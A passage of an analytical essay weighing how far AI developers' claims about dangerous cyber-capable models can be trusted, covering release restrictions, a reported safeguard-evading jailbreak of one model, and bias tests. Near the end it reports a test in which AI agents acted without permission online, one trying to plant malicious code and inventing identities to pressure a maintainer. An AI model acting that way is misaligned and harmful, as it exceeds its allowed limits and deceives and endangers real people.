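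But Anthropic gave up sales by withholding the model. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) put the lost revenue in the billions. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen questioned whether safety was the real reason, and suggested that Anthropic might lack the computing power for a general release. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Anthropic was suffering frequent outages and limiting use at peak times. If Anthropic did lack the computing power, it lost much less, because it could not have served those customers anyway.

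A shortage of computing power doesn't fully explain why Anthropic chose its customers by whether they maintain critical software, since a company with that problem can instead raise its price or limit how much each customer uses. The public release of Fable 5 two months later fits either explanation, since Anthropic might have been waiting for more computers or for better safeguards.

Marketing and real concern can also coexist. The developer Simon Willison accepted the security case on the day of the launch, writing in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the restriction "sounds necessary to me", though he had not tested the model.

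### The restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, the US government barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using Fable 5 or Mythos. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. The government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that let Fable 5 search for vulnerabilities. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic built a system to detect and block such attempts. Fable 5 returned the next day.

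OpenAI was affected as well. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked for a staggered release. According to the Center for AI Safety, the request reportedly reflected similar concerns about hacking. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

These events made it riskier for a developer to call its own model dangerous. In April, Anthropic could decide for itself how many sales to give up. By the end of June, a developer that made such a claim risked losing every foreign customer overnight, or having to wait for officials before a launch. A company that exaggerated would take those risks for a model it could have sold safely, so developers' claims of high capability deserve somewhat more trust than before.

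The new risk also gave developers a reason to play their models down. In April, Anthropic had stressed how far Mythos Preview surpassed Opus 4.6. In June, it called the jailbreak "narrow" and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models did. Each time, Anthropic chose the baseline that suited it, though both statements can be true, because the first is about an unrestricted model's abilities and the second is about a gap in a restricted model's safeguards.

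The restriction shows what officials feared, not that Fable 5 was dangerous, and the reported jailbreak concerned searching for flaws, not building exploits. flyingpenguin's *Why We Need a Separation of AI Church and State* alleges that the officials had not read the report they acted on. The blog is strongly hostile to the decision, so its account needs confirmation. It also describes Amazon as Anthropic's largest investor. If that is right, Amazon's report hurt a company it had a large stake in, which makes the report more credible. But Amazon also develops its own models, so its interests were mixed.

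Anthropic could have expected some reaction in April, since it had just announced that its model found flaws in every major operating system. Its relations with Washington were already bad. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wishing that the federal government "were not trying to destroy Anthropic". By late May, Fort was telling officials at NATO headquarters that one government directive could cut off their defences.

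The form and speed of the restriction were much harder to predict. Even Fort, whose company benefited from having given the warning, wrote that the restriction came sooner than anyone expected. Anthropic may also have hoped that withholding Mythos Preview would make a government ban less likely. Anthropic could not have known in April how much its claims would hurt it, so the June restrictions are weak evidence that it was sincere.

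OpenAI's behaviour later in the year is a better test. It paused part of its work on Astra in August and gave the model its highest rating, Critical, in September, when it already knew what the government might do. If such ratings were only advertising, the events of June should have made OpenAI more reluctant to use the highest one. The test isn't conclusive, because OpenAI still released Astra broadly, and California's law gave it a reason not to rate the model too low.

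### Should readers discount what companies say?

Technology writer Cal Newport responded to the launch in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* by advising readers to "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone independent has verified them.

It makes sense to discount a claim when its source has a motive to make it even if it is false. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a company with a strong motive would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. Hearing the company make the claim should raise the reader's confidence only from 50% to 60%. If a source with no stake would also make the claim 90% of the time if it were true, but only 10% of the time if it were false, hearing it from that source should raise the reader's confidence to 90%.

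Motives matter much less once others can check the evidence. OpenBSD's patch shows that the flaw existed, but Anthropic's motives still matter when judging how much human help the model had, because the patch doesn't show that.

Newport's own argument shows how hard the advice is to follow. Newport treats Mythos as incremental progress partly because it scored 83.1% on a cybersecurity benchmark, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6, and because Anthropic had already said that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 zero-days. The benchmark scores and the zero-day count both come from Anthropic. A critic can fairly argue that a company's numbers don't support its conclusion, but a critic who discounts those numbers can't also use them to show that the improvement was small.

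Some of Newport's evidence was also less independent than it looked. Newport cited Stanislav Fort, Bruce Schneier and the chief executive of Hugging Face as separate voices, but all three relied on Fort's experiment at AISLE. A reader pointed out in the comments that the chief executive was quoting it, and Schneier's blog post relied on it as well.

Newport concluded that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a handful of benchmarks. Later outside tests counted against this. Mythos Preview completed AISI's corporate network attack several times, while Opus 4.6 never did, and ExploitBench checked transcripts in which Mythos Preview built working browser exploits. But outside reviewers have not confirmed Anthropic's projection of more than a thousand critical flaws, so Newport was right to be cautious about that claim.

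Waiting for evidence was reasonable, even when that evidence later confirmed a claim. But a reader who gave the claims no weight in the meantime would have been badly prepared if they were true. It makes more sense to give an unsupported claim a little weight, and to give more to statements a company makes against its own interest. Anthropic's admission that Mythos Preview could not exploit the Linux flaws over a network, for example, was worth believing at once.

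### Evidence that would reveal bias

Forecasts can expose a bias that no single statement does. Lindner said in April that China would have a version of Mythos in "five or six months" and that an open-source one would follow within a year or two. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, after about four months. If that model counts as a version of Mythos, Lindner was roughly right about China but expected an open model much too late. The writer Gary Marcus wagered in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that Mythos was "probably not as bad as they say", which is harder to score because it sets no date and no measure of "bad".

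One forecast can miss by chance, so a test for bias needs many forecasts. Suppose an agency gives each of 20 harmful developments a 90% chance of happening, and only six, or 30%, happen. On average, it overstated the danger by 60 percentage points. If it had given each a 30% chance, the same six events would show no bias. Forecasts that use the NCSC's yardstick could be scored this way, and so could critics' predictions if they put numbers on them.

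Outside reruns reveal bias more quickly. If outsiders repeatedly get lower scores than a developer reported, the developer has been overstating its models, and if they get higher scores, as they did with Meta's tests, it has been understating them. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so an outside run of either would be valuable. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Chinese security company 360 has announced a tool that it says equals Mythos. The company could support that claim by letting someone else run the tool on the same benchmarks.

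Results that embarrass their publisher are also informative. In August, AISI reported that AI agents had acted without permission on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own cybersecurity tests. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes AISI's account of the worst case, in which an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve the code.

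AISI thereby admitted that its test had put real people at risk. But the incident also made AI look dangerous, which strengthens the case for an AI Security Institute. Findings that a model is weaker than people feared are better evidence that AISI isn't exaggerating the danger, and AISI has published some of these too, including its joint finding with CAISI that Kimi K3 built no complete exploits on ExploitBench.
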